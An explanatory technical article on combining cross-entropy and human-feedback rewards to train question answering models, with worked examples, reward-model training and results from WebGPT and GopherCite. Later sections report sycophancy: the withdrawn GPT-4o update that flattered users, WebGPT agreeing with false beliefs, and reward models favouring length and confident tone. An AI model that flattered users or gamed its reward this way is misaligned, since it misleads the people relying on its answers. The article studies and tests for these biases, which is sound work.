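# Combining cross-entropy with a human-feedback reward when training question answering systems

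## The two training signals and how they are added together

Most current question answering systems are built on a language model, which developers can train further on two kinds of signal. One is a collection of good answers to imitate. The other is a score for answers the model wrote itself, given by people or by a second model that predicts their judgement. Developers can use either signal alone, apply one after the other, or add the two into a single objective. Imitation tends to produce fluent text but gives the model no information about which departures from the example answer would be improvements. The scores do give that information, but a model trained on them alone can drift into narrow, repetitive text.

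### Three forms of question answering system

The oldest of the three forms picks an answer out of a document. The system receives a passage and a question and returns a span, given by its start and end positions in the passage. *DCN+* (Xiong, Zhong and Socher, 2017) describes a system like this for the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. A passage of 400 words allows about 80,000 spans, so the set of possible answers is large but finite, and every candidate is at least text that somebody wrote.

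In a second form, the model sees only the question and answers from what it learned in training. In the third, the system first searches a collection of documents, and the model writes a long answer from the question and the passages found. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. *A Survey of Large Language Model Agents for Question Answering* (2025) instead sorts systems by answer format and groups the second and third forms together as text generation. The model produces each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the question, any supplied context and the tokens it has already written. The number of possible answers is practically unlimited, and most of them are useless.

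### Cross-entropy and what it leaves out

Write $x$ for the question, with any retrieved passages attached, and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. A model with weights $\theta$ gives each next token a probability that depends on everything before it, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, set out:

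$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ pairs each question with a reference answer $y^*$. The cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. With $y^*_{<t}$ for the tokens of the reference answer before position $t$, it reads:

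$$L_{CE}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\right].$$

The cross-entropy loss is zero when the model gives the reference answer probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Training with this loss alone on example answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A span-picking system applies the same loss to positions in the text, so training raises the probability of the correct start and end.

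To see what one training step does, suppose the question is "What causes the tides?" and the model can give only three answers. Answer A is "The Moon", which is the reference answer. B is a clear two-sentence explanation involving the Moon and the Sun, and C is "The wind". The model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It computes these from raw scores, called logits, by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The negative gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is 1 minus the probability for the reference answer, and 0 minus the probability for every other answer, so the step pushes the three logits in the direction (+0.5, −0.3, −0.2). *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern for real models, showing that for each token position, a step raises the target token's logit and lowers the logit of every other token in the vocabulary.

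B is the best of the three answers, yet the step pushes it down, and pushes it down harder than C only because B was more probable. The loss, $-\log 0.5$, would be the same whether the other half of the probability were entirely on the good explanation or entirely on the wind. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) write in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* that under this objective "all negative outputs are equally wrong". Xiong and colleagues give an example from span picking. The question asks which team people consider one of the greatest in the history of American professional basketball, and the reference answer is "the Golden State Warriors team of 2017". The span "Warriors" is also correct, but the loss penalises it just as it penalises "history".

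The complaint needs one qualification for models that write text. Answers share tokens and the network uses the same weights for all of them, so a training step on the reference answer also makes answers that begin like it somewhat more likely. This effect depends on shared wording, whether or not the answers are good.

### Reward, baseline and KL penalty

A reward is a single number $r(x,y)$ that rates an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) it comes from a reward model, which developers fit to human judgements of answers. It can also come from an automatic check, such as word overlap with the reference answer. The training objective is the average reward of the answers that the model itself produces:

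$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

Ordinary differentiation does not work directly here, since the reward attaches to finished text and the model reached that text by a series of random draws. The way round is the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \,\nabla \log \pi$. The derivation is standard, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out in full. Applied to the average above, it gives the policy gradient ("policy" is the name in reinforcement learning for the model under training):

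$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

The method samples an answer, scores it, subtracts a baseline $b$ from the score, and adjusts the weights to make the answer more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. The baseline is an estimate of the usual reward for that question, such as the mean score of the other answers sampled for it. Subtracting the baseline changes the noise in the gradient estimates but not their average. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all answers always sum to 1, so pushes of equal strength on every answer, weighted by how often each occurs, cancel out.

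In the toy case, suppose the rewards are 0.2 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.0 for C. The model's average reward is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.0 = 0.4. Subtracting this baseline from the rewards gives −0.2, +0.6 and −0.4, and multiplying each result by the answer's probability gives the average push on the logits, (−0.1, +0.18, −0.08). A real run uses only sampled answers. If the model samples A without a baseline, the positive reward of 0.2 makes A more likely, although A is worse than the model's average answer. With the baseline, the same sample makes A less likely. Both methods give the same average push over many samples, but the baseline reduces the variance of a single sample's push on B from about 0.116 to 0.025.

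Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimal model under the reward-only objective $J$ puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on the few that tie for first place. This would hold even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the search were exhaustive. In practice, this collapse makes the model's text less fluent and less diverse. Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even when a person wants one good answer, as is usual in question answering. It can be used to measure the model's uncertainty, and because the single most likely output is often poor, methods that sample several answers and compare them do better.

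The usual guard is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\,[\log P(y) - \log Q(y)].$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric, which matters below. Before reinforcement learning starts, developers freeze a copy of the model, the reference model $\pi_{ref}$ (no relation to the reference answer, in spite of the name). During training they subtract a cost for drift from it:

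$$J_{KL}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{ref}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much reward the model must gain to offset a given amount of drift. Calculating the drift on sampled text takes little compute, since it only requires scoring the same tokens under both models and subtracting the log-probabilities.

### One divergence, two directions

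Both training signals turn out to minimise a KL divergence, and they do so from opposite ends. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on the subject, gives the argument in a few lines. For cross-entropy, let $\pi_{\mathcal{D}}$ be the distribution that the example answers come from. Then

$$D_{KL}(\pi_{\mathcal{D}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathcal{D}}}[\log \pi_{\mathcal{D}}(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathcal{D}}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

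The first part does not involve $\theta$, and the second is $L_{CE}$. Minimising $L_{CE}$ therefore minimises the forward divergence, from the data to the model.

For reinforcement learning with the KL penalty, define a target distribution by taking the reference model and multiplying the probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

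where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to 1. Lambert's name for this is the reward-tilted reference. Substitute it into the divergence from the model to the target:

$$D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\star) = D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\,r(x,y)\,] + \log Z(x).$$

Apart from the constant $\log Z(x)$, the right-hand side is $-J_{KL}/\beta$, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising this reverse divergence. In the toy case, with the starting probabilities as the reference model, the target distribution is about (0.38, 0.50, 0.12) at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, it puts more than 99.9% of the probability on B, which is nearly the collapse that the penalty is meant to prevent.

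The direction of the KL divergence determines which mistakes the loss penalizes most. In the forward direction, the samples come from the data, so the loss becomes huge wherever the data contain an answer to which the model gives almost no probability. The model therefore has to spread its probability over everything in the data, which is called mass-covering behaviour. In the reverse direction, the samples come from the model, so the loss penalizes only answers the model gives. The model can then miss a good answer with little penalty, which is called mode-seeking behaviour.

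The forward and reverse divergences can rank two imperfect models in opposite orders. Suppose the target gives 0.495 to each of two good answers and 0.01 to a bad one. The first model has probabilities (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), so it covers both good answers but gives the bad one 30% of the time. The second has (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and nearly always repeats one good answer. The forward divergence is 0.31 for the first model and 1.59 for the second, so the first is much better by that measure. The reverse divergence is 0.78 for the first and 0.63 for the second, so the second is better by that measure. A model that matched the target exactly would score zero on both, so the direction matters because real models fall short of the target.

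The two signals differ in their target as well as in the direction of the KL divergence they minimise. Cross-entropy trains the model towards the data, while the penalised reward trains it towards the tilted reference model. Norouzi and colleagues studied a case where both targets are the same distribution, which gives each output a probability according to its reward. They used an entropy bonus, which amounts to a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution. The two objectives then have the same optimum and differ only in how training reaches it.

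Cross-entropy is mass-covering only with respect to the training data, so it does not necessarily preserve what a model could already do. Lambert's lecture gives the example of a visual navigation experiment in which the test changed the rules slightly. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%.

The equivalence also requires the KL penalty. Lambert notes that several 2026 recipes for models that use tools, including GLM-5 and the Kimi models, drop this penalty. Those recipes mostly use rewards that a program can verify, which are much less prone to over-optimisation than a learned reward model, whose score can keep rising while real quality stalls. The case for keeping the penalty is stronger for a question answering system whose reward comes from human feedback.

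### The combined loss

Adding the two terms in one training stage gives the general form

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda\, L_{reward}, \qquad L_{reward} = -J_{KL},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the reward term and $\beta$ may be zero. The downhill direction for one question is

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r'(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

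with $r'$ for the reward less the KL cost. The same quantity, the gradient of a log-probability, appears in both halves. They differ in whose text it is, since the first uses an answer from the dataset and the second uses answers the model has just written. They differ in the multiplier too. It is always +1 for the reference answer, whereas the reward term can have a negative multiplier and so push down one particular bad answer.

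Because of this shared form, each term can be rewritten as a version of the other. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write cross-entropy as reinforcement learning in which the reward is 1 divided by the model's probability for the reference answer, and zero for any other answer. In the toy case, A gets a reward of 2, and the policy gradient is exactly (+0.5, −0.3, −0.2). Conversely, in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat rewards of 0 or 1 as a way of choosing data, so that the policy gradient becomes cross-entropy on the model's own successful answers, with more weight on questions it already tends to get right.

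Published formulas differ in sign and in which term carries the weight. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) maximises the sum of a penalised reward and $\gamma$ times a log-likelihood, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1/\gamma$ here.

Jiang and colleagues observe that developers mostly apply the two signals in sequence rather than combining them in one loss. The standard example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 with cross-entropy on demonstrations written by their labellers. They then fitted a reward model to the labellers' rankings of answers, and finally trained the fine-tuned model against that reward model by reinforcement learning. The plain version of this last step has no cross-entropy term. The demonstrations affect it only indirectly, through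 a KL penalty that keeps the new model close to a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model.

In a combined loss, the reference answers continue to influence every update. Song and colleagues describe the staged pipeline as the special case that puts all the weight on one source at a time. The order can matter. When Fu and colleagues ran 350 steps of supervised fine-tuning and then switched to reinforcement learning, accuracy dropped for a while after the switch, which they attributed partly to forgetting. Their tasks were maths problems with automatic rewards, so the finding may not apply to answers that people judge.

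One source of confusion deserves a warning. Anyone who reads the code of an RLHF system will find a cross-entropy in the training of the reward model as well. For a preference pair in which people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, Ouyang and colleagues minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is a cross-entropy on the question "which of the two won?". It adjusts the reward model, and it never raises the probability that the answering model gives to any text. The cross-entropy term in the combined loss is the other one, on the words of an answer.

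### One update of the combined loss

In the toy case, cross-entropy pushes the logits of A, B and C by (+0.5, −0.3, −0.2), and the reward term pushes them by (−0.1, +0.18, −0.08). The KL penalty adds nothing to the first update because the model and its frozen copy are still identical, so the divergence is at its minimum. With weight λ on the reward term, the combined push is 0.5 − 0.1λ on A, −0.3 + 0.18λ on B and −0.2 − 0.08λ on C.

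| λ | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C | Probability rises for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 | A |
| 1 | +0.40 | −0.12 | −0.28 | A |
| 2 | +0.30 | +0.06 | −0.36 | A |
| 3 | +0.20 | +0.24 | −0.44 | A and B |
| 5 | 0.00 | +0.60 | −0.60 | B |

The logit of B rises only when λ exceeds 0.3/0.18, about 1.67. At λ = 1, which looks like an even split, B still loses ground even though its reward is five times that of the reference answer, A. The probability of B needs a slightly larger λ to rise, because the three answers compete. At λ = 2 the logit of B goes up, but that of A goes up faster, and the probability of B falls slightly. For a small step, the probability of B starts to rise at a λ of about 2.19. Between 2.19 and roughly 4.32, A and B both gain at the expense of C, and above that A starts to lose probability. These results cover only the first step, and finding where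 the probabilities settle for each λ takes a separate calculation.

The two terms push A in opposite directions because its reward, 0.2, is below the model's average of 0.4. If people had rated "The Moon" above that average, both terms would have pushed A up, and λ would have affected only how fast it rose.

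## Turning human judgements of answers into a reward

In the toy case, the rewards (0.2, 1.0 and 0.0) were given. A real training run needs a reward for every answer the model samples, and paying people to read them all would be too expensive. Developers therefore collect human judgements on a smaller set of answers and fit a reward model to predict rewards for the rest.

### Judges, sources and labels

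The judges are usually a few dozen paid contractors. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 for InstructGPT after a screening test. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web before answering. They used 56 contractors, and the busiest five supplied about half of the data. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) kept only raters whose preferences matched the researchers' own on at least 85% of a set of test items. Such filtering makes the labels more consistent, but the reward then reflects the researchers' preferences as well as the raters'.

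Even selected judges often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs of their training labelers chose the same answer 72.6% of the time, and the figure for WebGPT was 73%.

A judge who sees only the answer has to know the subject or look it up, so WebGPT and GopherCite, the system that Menick and colleagues built at DeepMind, both require the model to supply evidence with its answer. WebGPT collects passages from the pages it visits and cites them. GopherCite writes its answer and one quotation as a single string, and a constraint on sampling keeps the quotation word for word the same as the source. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues asked contractors whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, and did not require them to do independent research. Menick and colleagues asked raters for two yes-or-no verdicts on each answer. An answer was "plausible" if it was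 a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true.

Their reward model receives exactly what the rater saw, which is the question, the answer and the quotation, without the rest of the document. This keeps the model's task the same as the rater's, but neither can detect whether the next paragraph of the document retracts the quoted claim.

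Most projects ask labelers to compare answers, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one consistently over time. Ouyang and colleagues had a labeler rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 preference pairs from each ranking. Nakano and colleagues collected, among other labels, claim-by-claim annotations of support and relevance and a comparison on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". They trained the reward model on the final comparison alone, and merged "much better" with "better". When they had the model predict some of the other labels as well, its accuracy did not improve significantly.

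### From preference pairs to a score

The loss for preference pairs appeared earlier without a derivation. Suppose that each answer has a score $r$, and that the odds of a person preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ are $e^{r(x,y_w)}$ to $e^{r(x,y_l)}$. This assumption is called the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of the preference is then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

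and the negative logarithm of the probability of the label that the person gave is the loss.

For the question about the tides, suppose a person preferred B, the clear explanation, to A, "The Moon", and an untrained reward model scores B 1.5 and A 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of σ(1) = 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the person had preferred A, the loss would have been 1.313. The slope of the loss is −0.269 for B's score and +0.269 for A's, so a gradient descent step of size 1 applied directly to the scores moves them to 1.769 and 0.231. The probability rises to 0.823 and the loss falls to 0.195. In practice the step changes the network's weights, so the scores of similar answers change too.

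Nakano and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each answer. The loss on a tie is 0.813 when the two answers' scores differ by 1, and it falls to its minimum of 0.693 when the scores are equal.

With this loss, the gap between two answers' rewards reflects how much judges agree on which is better. If 73 people in 100 prefer B, the average loss is lowest when B's reward is about 1 higher than the other answer's. If only 60 do, it is lowest at a gap of about 0.4. More disagreement among judges therefore produces smaller gaps, so the reward term has less influence at the same weight λ.

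Adding the same number to every answer's score for a question leaves the loss unchanged, so the data determine only the differences between scores. Ouyang and colleagues shift their scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations average zero. The baseline removes this kind of offset from the policy gradient, but the offset does affect any rule that compares scores across questions.

Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the preferences of four, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labelers in the training set and 69.6% of those in the held-out group. The small drop suggests that the models learned more than the habits of particular labelers, although all the labelers came through the same hiring process.

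The reward model's 72.4% accuracy may still be below the best achievable, even though labelers agree with each other only 72.6% of the time. Suppose five people in six prefer the same answer in every pair. Two randomly chosen judges then agree 72% of the time, but a predictor that always picks the majority's choice is right 83% of the time. If instead people are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, judges again agree about 72% of the time, but no predictor can do better than that. The agreement rate alone does not show which case holds, so the best achievable accuracy is somewhere between about 73% and 84%.

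More labels seem to help more than a bigger reward model. In WebGPT, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, while doubling the parameters raised it by about 0.4. Rankings can cause overfitting because each answer appears in several pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update prevented this and required scoring each answer only once.

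### Systems that answer with sources

WebGPT and GopherCite are the most thorough early tests of such a reward on question answering. Neither uses cross-entropy during reinforcement learning, so they show what the reward alone adds after supervised fine-tuning.

WebGPT works in a text version of a browser. At each step the model receives a summary of the current state and issues a command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer from the question and the quotations. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Contractors supplied about 6,200 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons. About 16,000 of the comparisons were used to train the final reward models.

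Nakano and colleagues used the reward for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest, with no further training. Compared with the supervised model's answers, people preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers 58% of the time and the best of 64 answers from the supervised model 68% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little improvement over best-of-64 alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that reinforcement learning makes the sampled answers less varied and over-optimises the reward model more easily. They also report that careful tuning of the supervised model closed much of the gap they had first seen, so comparisons against a hastily trained baseline can mislead.

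Judges preferred the answers of Nakano and colleagues' best system to those of the contractors who had written its demonstrations 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The 56% is more informative because the system and the contractors wrote in a similar style with references, and the judges had detailed instructions. For the Reddit comparison, Nakano and colleagues removed the references and hired new judges, who may still have recognised the difference in style.

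GopherCite started from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Menick and colleagues had no demonstrations to begin with, so they prompted Gopher with a few examples, had people rate the outputs, and ran supervised fine-tuning with cross-entropy only on the answers that raters found both plausible and supported. They fine-tuned for just 60 steps to keep the model close to the original. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 33,242 rated pairs. Its loss was the average of the preference loss and a loss for predicting whether an answer was both plausible and supported.

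Raters then judged answers to 115 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 121 questions from ELI5. The table gives the share of answers they found both plausible and supported.

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
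| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

The dataset's own answers and evidence scored 83.5% on Natural Questions. Because there are so few questions, the 90% interval around each figure is 6 to 8 points either way, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain on both datasets. The gain from choosing among many answers is much larger than this uncertainty. When only one answer is sampled, reinforcement learning raises the score by about ten points on each dataset.

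GopherCite also used the reward score to decide when to decline a question, returning "I don't know" if its best answer scored below a fixed threshold. When it declined 30% of the questions, 90% of its remaining answers passed on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5. A single threshold relies on scores being comparable across questions, which the preference loss does not ensure. The second loss probably matters here because its labels describe a single answer.

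An answer can be supported by a source and still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The system has to quote a source, and few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so it is hard for it to give a better answer. Nakano and colleagues see a related problem in their own procedure, which rewards the model for selecting references that labelers will find convincing, whether or not they reflect the evidence fairly.

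### Rewards for single sentences

When an answer of several sentences contains one false claim, a single score for the whole answer does not show where the error is. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark individual errors instead. They fine-tuned a small model, T5-large, on 1,000 reference answers to ambiguous factual questions, with relevant passages supplied for each question. Workers then marked three kinds of error in about 2,800 of the model's outputs. They marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text by sub-sentence, false or unverifiable claims by sentence, and missing information for the answer as a whole.

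Each kind of error gets its own reward model, $R_k$, and each segment $j$ of the answer receives a score at its last token, $T_j^k$. The reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of that kind of error and the last part is the KL penalty for a single token.

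An invented example shows the effect of rewarding each sentence separately. Suppose an answer has three sentences, the second of which is false, and their factual rewards are +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Reinforcement learning credits each token with the rewards that come after it, minus a baseline estimate of those rewards. If the baseline is +0.25 for the current sentence and each one after it, and there is no discounting, the first sentence gets 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, the second 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the third 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. The update discourages the false sentence most and makes the last one more likely. If the same total of 0.5 arrives as one score at the end, and the baseline stays at 0.75 throughout, all three sentences get −0.25, so the update discourages the correct sentences as much as the false one.

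For comparison, Wu and colleagues had the same workers compare pairs of whole answers and trained an ordinary reward model on those labels. It predicted the preferences with only 57.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The reward model for missing information, also tested on pairs, reached 70.9%. The other two reached 69.6% for relevance and 77.8% for facts, but they classify single segments, so their figures can't be compared with accuracy on pairs. Marking errors took no longer than comparing answers, about six minutes a question, while workers in an earlier project needed about 15 minutes to write one reference answer.

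On 200 test questions, people judged the sentence-level system's answers more complete than those of the system trained with the ordinary reward in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. The sentence-level system also made fewer factual errors. Overall, people preferred its answers on 61 questions (30.5%) and the other system's on 49 (24.5%), with the rest ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sentence-level system was also more factual and more complete than a model trained with cross-entropy on reference answers to all the training questions, even though those answers had cost far more to write.

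Choosing the weights $w_k$ is in effect choosing a style of answer. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4, with the others fixed, made answers about a third shorter on average, less factual and less complete. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers grew by about three quarters and the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factual reward, the model answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up.

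In a separate test on toxic text, again with a KL penalty, the reward came from an automatic toxicity detector trained on human labels. Scoring after every sentence led to lower toxicity than a single score at the end (0.081 against 0.130). It also left the text more predictable to another language model, which is a rough sign of fluency.

### Ratings from people who use the system

Once a system is in use, its users can supply judgements at almost no cost, usually as a single mark on one answer, such as a thumbs-up. Learning from such marks is called bandit learning because each mark rates only the answer the system gave, not the others it could have given.

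For a system that picks spans, giving a reward of 1 to an answer the user marks correct again turns the policy gradient into cross-entropy on that answer. If the user marks the answer wrong, the update can only lower the probability of that one span. This provides little information when a passage has tens of thousands of possible spans, so learning depends heavily on how often the initial model is right. Gao, Choi and Artzi (2022), in *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering*, simulated users by checking predicted spans against the answers in existing datasets. Models initially trained on a small number of labelled examples improved greatly. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, then collected feedback from real users over thousands of interactions, and the system kept improving from one round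 to the next.

Those users could check an answer against a passage. Users of a general assistant often cannot, so their ratings reflect how an answer makes them feel as much as whether it is right. OpenAI met this problem when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April because the model had become excessively agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

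*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an additional reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that this signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The automatic evaluations and the trials with a small share of users had also looked good, though some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations that decided the release measured sycophancy.

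Adding a user-rating signal to the main reward can favor flattery even if every rating is honest. In a hypothetical example, the main reward gives 1.0 to an answer that corrects the user and 0.4 to one that flatters, while the user-rating signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. With weight $w$ on the user signal, the correction leads by 0.6 − 0.7$w$, so the flattering answer scores higher once $w$ exceeds about 0.86.

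### A reward built from reference answers

A team with no budget for judges can build a reward from a dataset of questions and answers. Lins and Xu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Alignment*, did this with 100,000 examples from MS MARCO, a dataset of questions paired with web snippets and reference answers. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters generated three answers to each question, and a separate model turned these and the reference answer into vectors. In each pair of generated answers, the one whose vector was closer to the reference answer's counted as preferred, so human judgement entered only through the people who wrote the reference answers. The rest of the method is ordinary RLHF, with a reward model fitted to the pairs and reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

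Supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset is the useful comparison because it uses the reference answers as targets, whereas reward-based training uses them to produce a ranking. The table gives scores in percent. ROUGE-L measures how much of an answer's wording matches the reference answer in the same order. The last row averages four datasets of questions about whether a claim is factual or fair.

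| Test | Llama 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward from reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO with search, ROUGE-L | 24.7 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| TriviaQA with search, exact match | 66.9 | 53.3 | 77.4 |
| TriviaQA without search, exact match | 57.1 | 1.2 | 59.6 |
| TruthfulQA with search, one correct choice | 40.9 | 36.6 | 41.4 |
| Fact and fairness checks with search, accuracy | 78.4 | 61.0 | 79.0 |

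On the dataset used for training, the supervised fine-tuned model does slightly better than the reward-trained model. On every other dataset, it does worse than the model it started from, while the reward-trained model does as well as before or better. Lins and Xu attribute the drop to overfitting, and the pattern is consistent with the visual navigation experiment in Lambert's lecture.

Lins and Xu's main claim is that the method beats supervised fine-tuning by up to 50 times out of domain. That figure comes from the third row, where fine-tuning fell to 1.2%. In the same row, the method scores 2.5 points higher than the unmodified Llama 3. Exact match also gives no credit for a correct answer worded differently, so part of fine-tuning's drop may be a change of format. Lins and Xu report the best of five trials for each generation task, which inflates every method's score, especially when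 results vary widely between trials.

The study shows that a reward can transfer better than imitation, but not that people like the result, because no person judged any of these outputs. The measure of closeness can also give a correct answer a low score for including an explanation. One true-or-false question was whether the lungs contain alveoli and air sacs, and the reference answer was "true". The trained model's answer, "TRUE", scored 1.0, while Llama 3's answer, "TRUE" followed by a sentence of explanation, scored 0.04. A reward like this would score B, the good explanation of the tides, well below a bare "The Moon".

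### Testing a reward model for known biases

Reward models learn whatever features distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones in the labels, including some that have little to do with quality. The most common of these are length, a confident tone and agreement with the user. A tester can check for each before training starts, usually with only a few hundred answers.

A rule that always picks the longer of two answers is a baseline for checking whether the reward model relies on length. If that rule predicts 60% of held-out preferences and the reward model predicts 65%, length could account for most of what the model has learned above chance. The model's accuracy on pairs where people chose the shorter answer is then a better test than its overall accuracy. Another check is to add a true but irrelevant sentence to a good answer, which should not raise its score. The desired length is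 a choice, as the relevance weights of Wu and colleagues show, so the judges' instructions should state it.

A reward model's preference for a confident tone is harder to deal with, because human judges share it and can be persuaded by wrong answers. Nakano and colleagues warn that WebGPT's citations make its answers look more authoritative than their accuracy warrants. One check is to take a question with a known answer and compare the reward model's scores for a false statement in a firm tone and a true one with appropriate hedges. For systems that cite sources, a good control is one that Menick and colleagues used on human raters. They kept the correct answer but replaced its evidence with a random sentence from the same document, and the share of answers that raters found plausible and supported dropped from 83.5% to 3.5%. A reward model's scores should fall similarly steeply after the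 same swap.

To test whether WebGPT agreed with users' false beliefs, Nakano and colleagues wrote questions on 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, each in a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming version ("Why did the government fake the moon landing?" is an affirming one). WebGPT's answers tended to be less accurate when the question affirmed the false belief, though the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The same questions can test a reward model. The tester writes one true and one false answer on each topic and compares the gap between their scores across the three versions. The scores themselves can't be compared across versions because the preference loss lets their overall level vary from question to question. If the gap shrinks or reverses when the question affirms the belief, the reward model favours agreement with the user.

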